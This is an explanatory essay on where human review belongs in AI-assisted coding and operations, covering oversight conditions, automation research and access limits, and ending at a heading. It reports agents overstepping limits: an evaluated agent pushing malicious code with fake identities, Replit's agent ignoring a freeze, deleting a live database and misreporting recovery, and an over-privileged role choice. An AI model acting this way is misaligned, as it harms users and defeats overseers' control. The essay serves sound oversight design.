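# Where human review belongs in AI-assisted coding and operations

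## Oversight points and what makes one meaningful

Software teams now use AI tools to write code, run commands, trace the causes of outages and repair live systems. An oversight point is a place in that work where a person can inspect, change, refuse or stop what the tool does. Examples include an approval prompt before a tool deletes a file, a review of finished code and a button that halts a release. Some oversight points give the person real control, but at others the person does little more than sign off.

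Many of the tools are agents, AI systems that plan steps and carry them out with tools such as a command line, where engineers type instructions to a computer. An engineer at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, built an agent in a couple of days and described it as "just an LLM [large language model] calling tools in a loop". Given a single prompt, it investigated why a web service slowed down about every four hours. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a feature to a large body of code, runs the tests and submits the result for review. The software around the model, called a harness, orders the steps, checks outputs and handles failures. The paper lists human oversight and approval gates among the parts of the harness's design, so a team that wants an oversight point has to build one.

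Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping running software available and repairing it when it fails. AIOps is the use of AI to detect, group, diagnose or repair faults in running systems. Lex Neva, writing for Honeycomb, lists anomaly detection, log analysis, automated root cause analysis and automated incident response among the products on sale. Neva worries that a wrong suggestion during an outage would waste critical time. Tools for SRE and AIOps are usually semi-autonomous, completing some steps alone and relying on people for others.

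### A change to a checkout service

This example uses a fictitious shop and illustrative numbers. The shop's checkout service takes a customer's basket, charges the card through an outside payment company, and records the order in a database. When the payment company takes more than 10 seconds to respond, the request times out and the customer sees an error. An engineer writes a ticket to make checkout retry card payments that time out. The ticket is already an oversight point, because the engineer who hands it to an agent also decides which files, passwords and systems the agent can reach.

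The agent reads the code and returns a plan for checkout to retry a timed-out payment up to three times and count the retries in a new column in the orders table. At this oversight point, a person can change the work before any code exists. Ruth, a senior engineer who knows the payment code, reads the plan and spots a fault. If a payment times out after the payment company has charged the card, a retry would charge the customer twice. She has the agent add a reference number that stays the same across attempts so the payment company can recognise a repeat.

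The agent edits files, installs a library, runs the tests and alters a test database. Before some of these steps, it stops and shows a permission prompt, a request to approve that one action. Each prompt is an oversight point, and so is the time between prompts, when an engineer watching the session can interrupt it. Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the shared code. A reviewer reads the changed lines, then approves them, requests changes or rejects them.

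The approved change goes to production, the live systems that serve real users. The shop releases it to 5 percent of customers first and to everyone a day later. An engineer monitors the error rate and can halt the release or order a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. The engineer sees nothing wrong because the payment company responds quickly that week and the new code rarely runs.

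On Friday evening the payment company slows down badly and card payments start to time out. Ten customers a second try to pay by card, and each occupies a worker, a process that serves one customer at a time. The number of busy workers equals the arrivals per second multiplied by the seconds each customer holds a worker. Under the old code, a failing payment held a worker for 10 seconds, so card payments would have occupied 10 × 10 = 100 of the shop's 200 workers. Card customers would have seen an error, but customers paying by other means would have got through on the remaining 100. Under the new code, a failing payment makes four attempts of 10 seconds each, so card payments need 10 × 40 = 400 workers. The shop has only 200, so checkout stops for everybody.

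Alerts arrive from several services at once. The shop's AIOps tool groups them into one incident and attaches a diagnosis that checkout has run out of workers. The diagnosis is true, but the shortage is a symptom of the repeated attempts. The engineer on duty has two oversight points, first to accept the diagnosis or look further, and then to approve or refuse the proposed repair, which is to double the workers from 200 to 400. Each worker makes one attempt every 10 seconds, so the repair would raise the load on the payment company from 20 requests a second to 40, when the company was failing at 10. Switching off the new attempts would be better. A rollback might also work, provided that the old code can run with the altered orders table.

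### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot proceed until a person decides, while a system with a human on the loop proceeds unless a person watching it intervenes. An engineer is in the loop when answering a permission prompt and on the loop when watching the session. A single oversight point can take either form. The shop's repair, for example, could wait for a click or run after two minutes unless someone cancels. An inattentive person causes a delay when in the loop but lets an unchecked action through when on it.

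In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) traces "in the loop" to an engineering requirement for a person who could halt a system, which is closer to what many engineers now call "on the loop". It accuses policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to move people further from the controls, and says it is dangerous to assume that a human anywhere near the loop can oversee a complex system. Its main example is a Soviet officer faced with false warnings of nuclear attack. A programmer with a day to read a pull request has far more time to decide, so the warning applies best to outages. Saxton (2026), also writing about weapons in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, adds two positions: before the loop, where a person shapes the data and the model, and out of the loop, where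 there is no time to step in. An engineer who sets the agent's limits along with the ticket is before the loop in much the same sense.

When a person takes part in a process matters as much as what their role is called. In IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* (2026), Aron Lindberg, a professor of information systems, contrasts people who take part throughout an automated process with people who come in only at the end. In semiconductor design, for example, algorithms generate alternatives from a human request, and an engineer weighs them for heat and time to market. If the designers of a process meant to automate everything, Lindberg says, the person at the end can be "pro forma". A team that let the checkout agent run undisturbed and looked only at the pull request would be close to that second arrangement, though a good reviewer with enough time could still make the review meaningful.

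### Conditions for a meaningful check

A check gives a person real control when five conditions hold:

- The person has the information that bears on the decision, and some of it comes from a source other than the tool's own account.
- The person has time to read it and think before the action takes effect.
- The person is competent in the matter at hand, which seniority alone does not guarantee.
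- The person has authority to refuse, and does not suffer for using it.
- A refusal still changes the outcome.

*A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) concludes that approvers need context that does not come from the agent. It describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed from a cyber evaluation. The institute had given agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unauthorized actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to vouch for the change and press a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer caught the attempt before the code was merged, so refusing the change kept it out of the project.

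On authority, Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that companies must name the person responsible and let that person object without penalty, since otherwise nobody will intervene. Someone with responsibility but no power is a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term, cited in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, for the human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. The same article mentions that Amazon reportedly requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. This rule gives the review to someone with competence and authority, but it doesn't give reviewers more time, and they may have less if a few people have to handle most of the approvals.

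Philosophers and lawyers have worked on a stricter definition. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to influence the system, including both the authority to refuse and a refusal that works. Epistemic access is adequate knowledge of the situation, the system and the effects of stepping in, which requires information, competence and time. Self-control and fitting intentions go beyond the list above. A reviewer who is half asleep lacks self-control in this sense, and one who only wants to empty the queue lacks fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects these requirements to the design of the overseer's job, and suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more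 likely. These are arguments about what "effective" should mean, and no one has measured what share of faults a team catches when it meets all four requirements. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the same oversight can be effective in one context and not in another.

Ruth's week has both. On Tuesday she has a one-page plan, the payment company's own documentation, a free hour, and years of experience with payment code. Her team lets any reviewer send a plan back, and sending this one back adds a few minutes to the agent's work. All five conditions hold, and she prevents the double charges. But a meaningful check can still miss a fault, and she does not notice the 40 seconds because the plan leaves out how many workers the shop has and she does not think to ask.

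On Friday evening she is on call. The AIOps tool shows her a graph of busy workers, a one-line diagnosis and a proposal to double the workers, which will run in two minutes unless she cancels it. The screen doesn't mention that week's change to checkout or show how many requests are going to the payment company. Customer service calls while she is reading, and she has never managed the shop's servers. She is allowed to cancel, but anyone at the shop who cancels an automated repair has to account on Monday for the lost sales. She cancels with ten seconds left, then finds that the tool started the new servers early to save time and that they are already sending payments. She is as able as she was on Tuesday, but none of the five conditions was met.

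### Hebert's argument about placement

*AI: Where in the Loop Should Humans Go?* (2025) is the best-known practitioner's essay on this question. Fred Hebert, a staff site reliability engineer at Honeycomb, wrote it for the company and republished it on his own site, *My bad opinions*, in March 2025. He draws on cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines share difficult work, to develop questions for teams that are about to buy or build an AI tool. Hebert reports no experiment of his own, but the essay is valuable because it connects decades of research on automation to tools that were then new.

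Its first idea is the context gap. Designers build any automation from a narrow definition of a controlled environment, which can widen as the tool gains autonomy but stays limited. People start with a broad situation and narrow it until they can solve something. The two therefore work as a kind of team, each updating the other. At the shop on Friday, the tool has only alerts and worker counts, while Ruth has the context of a change she discussed on Tuesday, if something prompts her to recall it. Hebert concludes that some changes are safe to roll back, some are not, and sometimes it is best to wait. Where waiting may be the right answer, a team needs either automation that requires human input before it acts or a fast way to disable several pieces of automation together.

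Hebert also asks readers to judge the person and the tool as one joint system. Suppose the AIOps tool alone finds the right cause in 8 outages out of 10, and Ruth alone in 7. Neither number is enough to predict how the two will do together. If she accepts every suggestion, they get 8. If she knows the cause in the two cases where the tool fails, and trusts her own judgment there, they get 10. They could also get fewer than 7 if wrong suggestions draw her away from causes she would have found alone. Majors and Hebert (2025) made the same point in *AIOps*, a conference talk to site reliability engineers, to argue against listing what humans do better and what machines do better, a habit that goes back at least to a list the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951.

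The third idea separates automation that augments the person from automation that augments the machine. A search tool lets an engineer get through more data, and a blind spot alert extends a driver's attention. An autoscaling controller, which adds and removes servers as traffic changes, extends the machine and hides the work. Hebert considers neither kind better in itself, but they fail differently. When automation of the machine reaches its limit, the operator faces a harder problem than they would have without it. The shop's tool may have doubled the workers correctly through a dozen busy weekends, and the first outage it leaves to Ruth is one where more workers do harm. A display of payment attempts beside the worker count would have augmented her instead. Hebert also warns that a person whose job shrinks to monitoring grows complacent and loses skill, and asks how strongly a tool steers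 its user, but does not say exactly where teams should put people.

Hebert disregards claims that better AI is "coming soon", because a tool that acts on production has to be able to do so now. He reasons that if AI ever surpasses all of a team's engineers, the team loses nothing by adopting it only then. This is sensible advice for a buyer but a weaker guide to where human review belongs, because the best place for a check depends on how often the tool errs and how much it produces, and both have changed since he wrote. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, dates the change to January 2026, when newer models began to write more and better code at most companies and engineering directors started to call review the bottleneck. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, likewise finds that the hard part of engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it.

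Some developers conclude that people should leave the middle of the process altogether. In a Hacker News discussion of Hebert's essay, a developer of the open-source coding agent Kwaak argued that a human belongs after the loop, since constant requests for permission turn the human into a tool. The developer conceded in the same comment that the agent was sometimes flaky and that its users had to read its proposed changes carefully. In *Beyond the quick-win*, the consultancy Thoughtworks rejects the idea that human review is a stopgap until AI improves. It blames many failures on badly designed workflows, though redesigning workflows is part of its business.

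In a later post, *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck*, Hebert describes a Honeycomb team that could no longer keep up with the code its agents produced. The team began to review the plan and the prompt together before the agent started, and became nearly hands-off with the code itself, which he calls more passive and risky. By his account, speed did not seem to drop and everyone knew more about what was going on, though some tests became hard to maintain without AI. The team later used the full procedure only for tasks that seemed to need it. These are one participant's impressions, but they partly support the objection, because the right placement of review did shift for Hebert, who had set progress aside.

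They do not support the stronger conclusion that better tools need less checking. If an agent makes half as many faults per change and the team merges three times as many changes (again illustrative), reviewers face one and a half times as many faults, with a third of the time for each change. Even as tools improve, teams still have to decide where in the loop to put people, and revisit that decision whenever the tool or the volume of work changes.

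### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps describe what a tool has taken over at any given point. It divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer sets four levels, although the term "autonomous agent" suggests only one. The checkout change involves all four functions twice, first as a coding task and then as an incident.

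| Stage | Coding task | Incident task |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent reads the ticket and the payment code | The AIOps tool collects alerts and worker counts |
| Analysing it | The agent works out where a timeout becomes an error | The tool groups the alerts and names a likely cause |
| Selecting an action | The agent plans three further attempts | The tool proposes twice as many workers |
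| Carrying it out | The agent edits files, runs tests and opens a pull request | The tool starts the new servers |

Ruth could refuse the proposal in both checks, but she took part in different stages. On Tuesday she gathered information from the payment company's documentation, did her own analysis and changed the selected action before the agent carried it out. On Friday the tool had finished the first three stages before she saw anything, so she controlled only the fourth. A team that describes both arrangements as "a human approves" misses this difference. For the same reason, a repair tool that gathers information automatically and leaves the analysis to an engineer may be safer than one that completes the first three stages itself and then asks for permission to act.

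Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and held that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. In a later reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where more than human information processing shapes the result. Outages provide a small example. An engineer who cannot tell why a service is failing may restart one server to see what happens, taking an action to gather information.

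## What supervising automation does to attention and skill

On Friday evening Ruth had two minutes and a poor screen. Spending months beside a tool that handled most outages before anyone looked at them would have affected her even with more time and a better screen. Psychologists studied this problem in factories, power stations and cockpits decades before software teams had agents. Their work suggests that people who supervise a machine may check it less closely, lose track of the system it controls and forget how to do the work themselves.

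### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may add to its human operators' problems instead of solving them. She wrote mainly about process industries, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument begins with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which there may be little support. The operator has to monitor the automation and, when it isn't working, take over or call someone more experienced.

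Taking over from automation requires skills the operator no longer practices. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, and the output settles quickly. Someone out of practice overshoots and corrects, then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the last correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

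Engineers can quickly lose practice when a tool takes over repairs. Suppose four engineers at the shop share 40 outages a year, so each handles ten (all numbers here are illustrative). If the shop buys an AIOps tool that repairs 36 of the 40, each engineer handles only one outage a year, and it is one the tool could not repair.

Watching the automation is also difficult because a company installs a computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than the operator can, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge thought operators couldn't do this in real time and could only judge whether the decisions looked acceptable. For example, an engineer with two minutes to stop a repair can't retrace how the tool reached its diagnosis.

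Bainbridge also noticed that the supervisors of her day were former manual operators, who relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Ruth spotted the double charge because she had years of experience with payment code. A colleague who joins after agents have taken over most of the coding will need another way to learn what she knows. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

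*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. A more recent blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies them to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. Case studies and analogies can show that a problem is plausible, but measuring it takes experiments that can separate several things that may go wrong at once.

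### Complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less when it is usually right. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) distinguish it from a failure of vigilance, which usually follows a long spell of watching. Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep up effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. A complacent engineer, by contrast, may be fresh and alert but see no reason to check the system.

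Alarms help with vigilance, and engineers on call already rely on them instead of staring at graphs. But people can become complacent about alarms too. Kaber and Endsley describe an airliner that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. Its flaps and slats were wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic warning for that mistake, but the warning failed and they did not check by hand.

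Some reduction in checking is reasonable. Suppose, again for illustration, that a tool gets 98 of 100 diagnoses right and a proper check takes 10 minutes. Checking all 100 takes 1,000 minutes and catches at most two errors, which is at least 500 minutes per error. If a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour, the engineer is right to check less. If it stops checkout on the busiest evening of the year, she should have checked, but she may not be able to tell the two cases apart when they arrive. Telling her to stay alert is therefore poor advice. Marking the repairs that could do serious harm would help more, so she can focus her checks on those.

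It is hard to make people pay attention. Some plants required operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also cited a study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators still made the decisions and had the added work of checking the computer. Engineers who face a long run of permission prompts have a similar problem.

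### Losing track of the system

An engineer who is paying full attention may still not know what is going on. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. It consists of perceiving the system's current state, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Bainbridge described it as a running picture that operators build from their own predictions and decisions. Ruth had two minutes to build that picture, whereas manual operators would sometimes come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

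Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot used the rudder to offset a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it close to the sea. On an ordinary day, the shop's retries could similarly hide trouble at the payment company, because the second attempt succeeds and nobody learns that the first one failed. Bainbridge proposed that the automation monitor unusual movements in what it controls. The new checkout code counted its retries in the orders table, but no one had displayed that count or set an alert on it.

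In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing. If so, an engineer who reads a finished diagnosis will know less about the outage than one who worked it out, even if both concentrate equally hard.

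Other experiments complicate this result. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students select and eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, at ten levels of automation. In some trials, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each, and the students had to continue by hand. In others, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students about the state of the task. Students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out actions and left the strategy to them. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated strategies together. They let the most boxes slip past when they worked entirely by hand.

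Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots reported that, with an autopilot, they planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. During an emergency, the autopilot may have relieved them of flying so they could work on the problem.

### What the pooled experiments found

Single experiments of this kind are small and disagree with one another. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends a 2014 meta-analysis that combined 18 of them. "DOA" means degree of automation, which is higher when a system takes over more stages of a task or acts with more autonomy within a stage. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the hypothesis that more automation improves results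 while the automation works and worsens them when it fails.

Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the systems from least to most automated and their results from worst to best, giving results equal ranks where the difference was not statistically significant. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. For three systems without ties, tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by three, the total number of pairs. If performance falls at every step up in automation, all three pairs are reversed and tau is −1. If one pair agrees and two are reversed, tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33.

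The last column of this table gives the average tau across the experiments that measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
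| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the lumberjack effect. The gain in routine work is well supported, but the loss after a breakdown is less certain. Five of the nine experiments found a loss, three found almost no relation and one found a small improvement. The researchers also tested only for an effect in the direction they expected. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Tau measures how consistently results get worse, so the value of −0.34 can't be used to estimate how many minutes an engineer would lose.

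The studies behind the situation awareness row disagree strongly. The navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris scored −0.84 both for awareness and for performance after the breakdown, and 0 for workload. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, scored +0.60 for awareness and +0.80 for workload. In that study, people with more automation knew more about the task but found it harder.

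The most important claim for placing oversight points is about the step from analysing information to selecting an action. The meta-analysis looked separately at six experiments that compared automation that helps gather and analyse information with automation that also helps select actions. In these experiments, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was stronger, at +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people who choose an action themselves remember more about the situation and can use that knowledge when the automation stops.

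This would support a tool that tells Ruth the workers are busy with repeated payment attempts and leaves the repair to her. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from those two, and their authors overlap. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), describes an earlier assumption that medium automation offers the benefits without the loss of awareness and skill. In the meta-analysis, however, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, and it recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would be serious.

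A team that accepts the trade-off still has to decide which side of it matters more. Suppose the shop can buy a tool that only analyses outages. Repairs take 30 minutes when its analysis is right and 40 when it is wrong. A second tool also selects and runs the repair, which takes 15 minutes when the tool is right and 120 when it is wrong. If both tools are wrong equally often, the second saves time overall when the error rate is below about 16 percent. Suppose that after a year the engineers using the second tool have lost practice, and repairs take 300 minutes when it is wrong. The threshold falls to about 5 percent. Even if the error rate had dropped from 10 percent to 7 during that year, the second tool would have gone from saving time to losing it. These numbers are illustrative, but a team can estimate its own from past outages and drills.

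### From the laboratory to software work

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in their reply to Kaber, counted only four that tested anyone else. One of the four tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured how well people did the main task after a breakdown, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation. The evidence for a loss after a breakdown therefore comes almost entirely from people who had learned the task for the experiment.

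In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning then reported a test of expert operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators followed procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Greater automation did not worsen their handling of failures, and it improved their awareness by the study's measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

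Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, but they dispute the simulator test of the lumberjack effect. They argue that the effect concerns failures of the support system, whereas in the simulator a valve in the plant failed while the support system kept working. To measure awareness, researchers asked operators which readings mattered, and an expert may know that without knowing the readings' values. The operators' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion.

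The objection about the valve is the most useful one for software teams. If the payment company slows down and the AIOps tool correctly identifies the cause, the situation resembles the nuclear simulator, where experts did no worse with more automation. If the tool misreads the outage, the lumberjack effect is relevant. Ruth had a slow payment company and a tool that misread the outage. Even her case doesn't fully match the meta-analysis, because its measure of takeover covers automation that has stopped completely. An AI tool may stop when its supplier has an outage, but it may also keep running and give wrong advice. The meta-analysis counted people who followed wrong advice under situation awareness, where the average effect was weaker and the experiments gave conflicting results.

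Engineers on call also differ from students in ways that could change the result in either direction. They know their systems and can read logs the tool did not select for them, which should make a takeover easier. But months of correct diagnoses from the same tool give them more time to become complacent than an afternoon in a laboratory does. Research on driving, where people also use automation for long periods, hasn't settled the question. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation and others finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

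A software team can therefore reasonably look for the lumberjack effect in its own outages, but it has only a weak basis for predicting how large the effect will be. Leaving the choice of repair to an engineer is easiest to justify when the tool's mistakes would be serious and the engineer has time to choose.

### Skills that people stop using

Skill loss takes longer to appear than complacency or lost awareness, and it needs a different remedy. A complacent engineer can recover by looking more carefully, and one who has lost track of the system can catch up if she has time. But an engineer who has forgotten how to trace a payment through the logs may not find the fault even if she has time and looks carefully.

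People have always lost skills they no longer need, but a team has to maintain any skill it still expects a person to use when automation fails. Most programmers can't write the machine instructions that their computers run. They don't need to, because compilers, the programs that translate code into those instructions, don't leave the job half done for a programmer to finish by hand. If the shop's plan for a failed diagnosis is that Ruth will find the cause herself, however, the shop is relying on her ability to find causes and has to maintain it.

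Bainbridge would shut a process down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, so nobody would need the skill to rescue it. Manual skill matters where the process has to keep running, as an aircraft in flight does. At the shop, a recommendations panel can switch itself off when it fails, and customers will hardly notice. Checkout can't do that without stopping sales, so someone has to be able to stabilise it. To stop maintaining this skill, the shop would need a safe automatic fallback, such as taking orders and charging the cards later.

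Skill also affects whether people want the job. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She wrote that monitoring without the confidence that comes from skill is one of the worst kinds of work, very boring but very responsible. It also gives the operator no chance to acquire the abilities the responsibility requires.

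### Drills and manual practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion for maintaining skills was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Where that was plainly unrealistic, she wanted them to practice on a simulator. A software team can do both. Engineers can diagnose some real outages without the AI tool and hold drills in which someone deliberately breaks a test copy of a service and the others repair it.

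Handling real outages manually takes little extra effort but may not give engineers much practice. If the shop's four engineers take back six of the 36 routine outages, each will get only one or two more a year, all easy. A monthly drill gives each engineer 12 practice sessions a year, and whoever runs it can choose hard cases.

The test copy can be simple. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Faults that develop over time need a simulator that changes over time. Ruth could learn to recognise busy workers from a screenshot of Friday's graph, but she would have to watch the shortage build up to see how retries cause it. Bainbridge also warned that practice in recognising known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, and recommended teaching general strategies. She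 found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack. Teams do this when they train engineers only to follow runbooks, which are written or automated procedures for known problems.

A drill should match the weakness it is meant to find. Switching off the AIOps tool tests whether engineers can still trace a fault themselves. To find out whether anyone checks the tool's diagnoses, the organiser can leave it running and plant a wrong one. To test awareness, the organiser can borrow Kaber and Endsley's method and pause the exercise to ask how many requests are going to the payment company and whether the number is rising. The organiser should plant wrong diagnoses only in drills. Bainbridge considered it a mistake to make a working system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

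There is little direct evidence for these remedies. Bainbridge drew on studies of training for fault diagnosis, but she argued for hands-on periods without testing them. The 2014 meta-analysis mentions earlier research in which experiencing a first failure of the automation during training affected people's later performance with it. None of its 18 experiments used such training, so they can't show whether it would reduce the loss after a breakdown. Better displays are another possible remedy. According to slides hosted by NASA, transparency can reduce the problems that follow a failure by supporting situation awareness. The meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, though it had too few experiments to rule one out.

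Practice can also give operators more time to diagnose a failure. Bainbridge suggested that they rehearse a first response until they can carry it out without thinking, and use the minutes this gains to work out what has happened. For the shop, this could mean switching off all payment retries before anyone looks for a cause. The response must suit every kind of failure it might be used for, which requires a good understanding of how the system fails. When damage occurs within a few seconds, people can't respond in time, and Bainbridge thought only a reliable automated response would do. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they could not build such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

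## Setting limits and agreeing the plan before the agent starts

An agent can delete a database faster than an engineer can read the command, so the engineer needs to decide before it starts whether it should have a password that permits deletion. Access limits like this control what the agent can do, while specifications, questions and plan approval settle what it should do. A team needs both, because an agent with well-chosen access can still write code that charges customers twice, and even a good plan doesn't prevent it from running a command that the plan doesn't mention.

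### Access limits

A credential is a password, key or role that a system checks before it carries out a request. The shop's agent needs to read the payment code, edit its own copy of the files and write to a test database. It doesn't need customers' card details or the production orders table. The engineer who assigns the ticket can give the agent its own credential that covers only the task, instead of letting it use hers.

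Such a login is easier to set up if the shop keeps its test and production systems apart. If the agent then damages a test database, the shop only has to reload it. A sandbox is an isolated part of a computer where the agent can install, edit and delete without affecting anything outside. These measures reduce the blast radius, which is how much of a system, and how many users, a wrong action can harm. They may also make developers more willing to delegate. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, and over half the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

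Many teams write the agent's limits in a prompt or in a file that it reads at the start of each session. An instruction such as "Never change the production database" is only part of the text from which the model produces its next step, along with the ticket, the code and a long run of error messages. The model will usually follow the instruction, but if it doesn't, nothing else stops the command. With a restricted login, the database checks the login's permissions and returns an error if they don't allow the change, regardless of what the model has read.

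| Measure | What enforces it | If the agent tries to delete live orders |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Only the model's tendency to follow it | The deletion succeeds |
| Deny list in the agent's settings | The software around the model | Listed commands fail, but others with the same effect may succeed |
| Sandbox with no route to production | The operating system and the network | The command finds no live database |
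| Login without permission to delete | The database | The database returns an error |

Rules in an agent's settings can be much weaker than they look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the rules people write to let the company's coding agent run some commands without asking for approval. By June 2026, 5 percent of active command-line users had allowed every command, and another 43 percent had allowed any command to a program that runs code, such as the Python interpreter. Since Python code can delete files and contact other computers, Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent.

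An agent that can grant access may also exceed its limits by creating a more powerful credential. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch. A login that could not create or assign such roles would have prevented this even without the check.

### Replit's deleted database

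Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters. It then deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

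Lemkin's team hadn't realised that the app used one database for both development and live data. The agent needed write access to the database for ordinary development, so it could also destroy the live records. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr found that the platform offered no way to enforce it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked at empty query results. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause because a model generated it after the event. The agent also wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it was a poor source on whether recovery was possible. A team should find out how to restore its data, and try it once, before the agent starts.

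Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only discuss and plan. The separation addresses the cause, because the agent works only on the development database by default. The planning mode would have let Lemkin keep asking questions without risk to his code, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a true freeze. Replit's documentation now describes production and development databases that run on different infrastructure. Replit's database tool opens the production database in read-only mode, which protects against accidental changes while browsing but does not restrict a program that connects with a password that allows changes.

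### How developers prepare an agent

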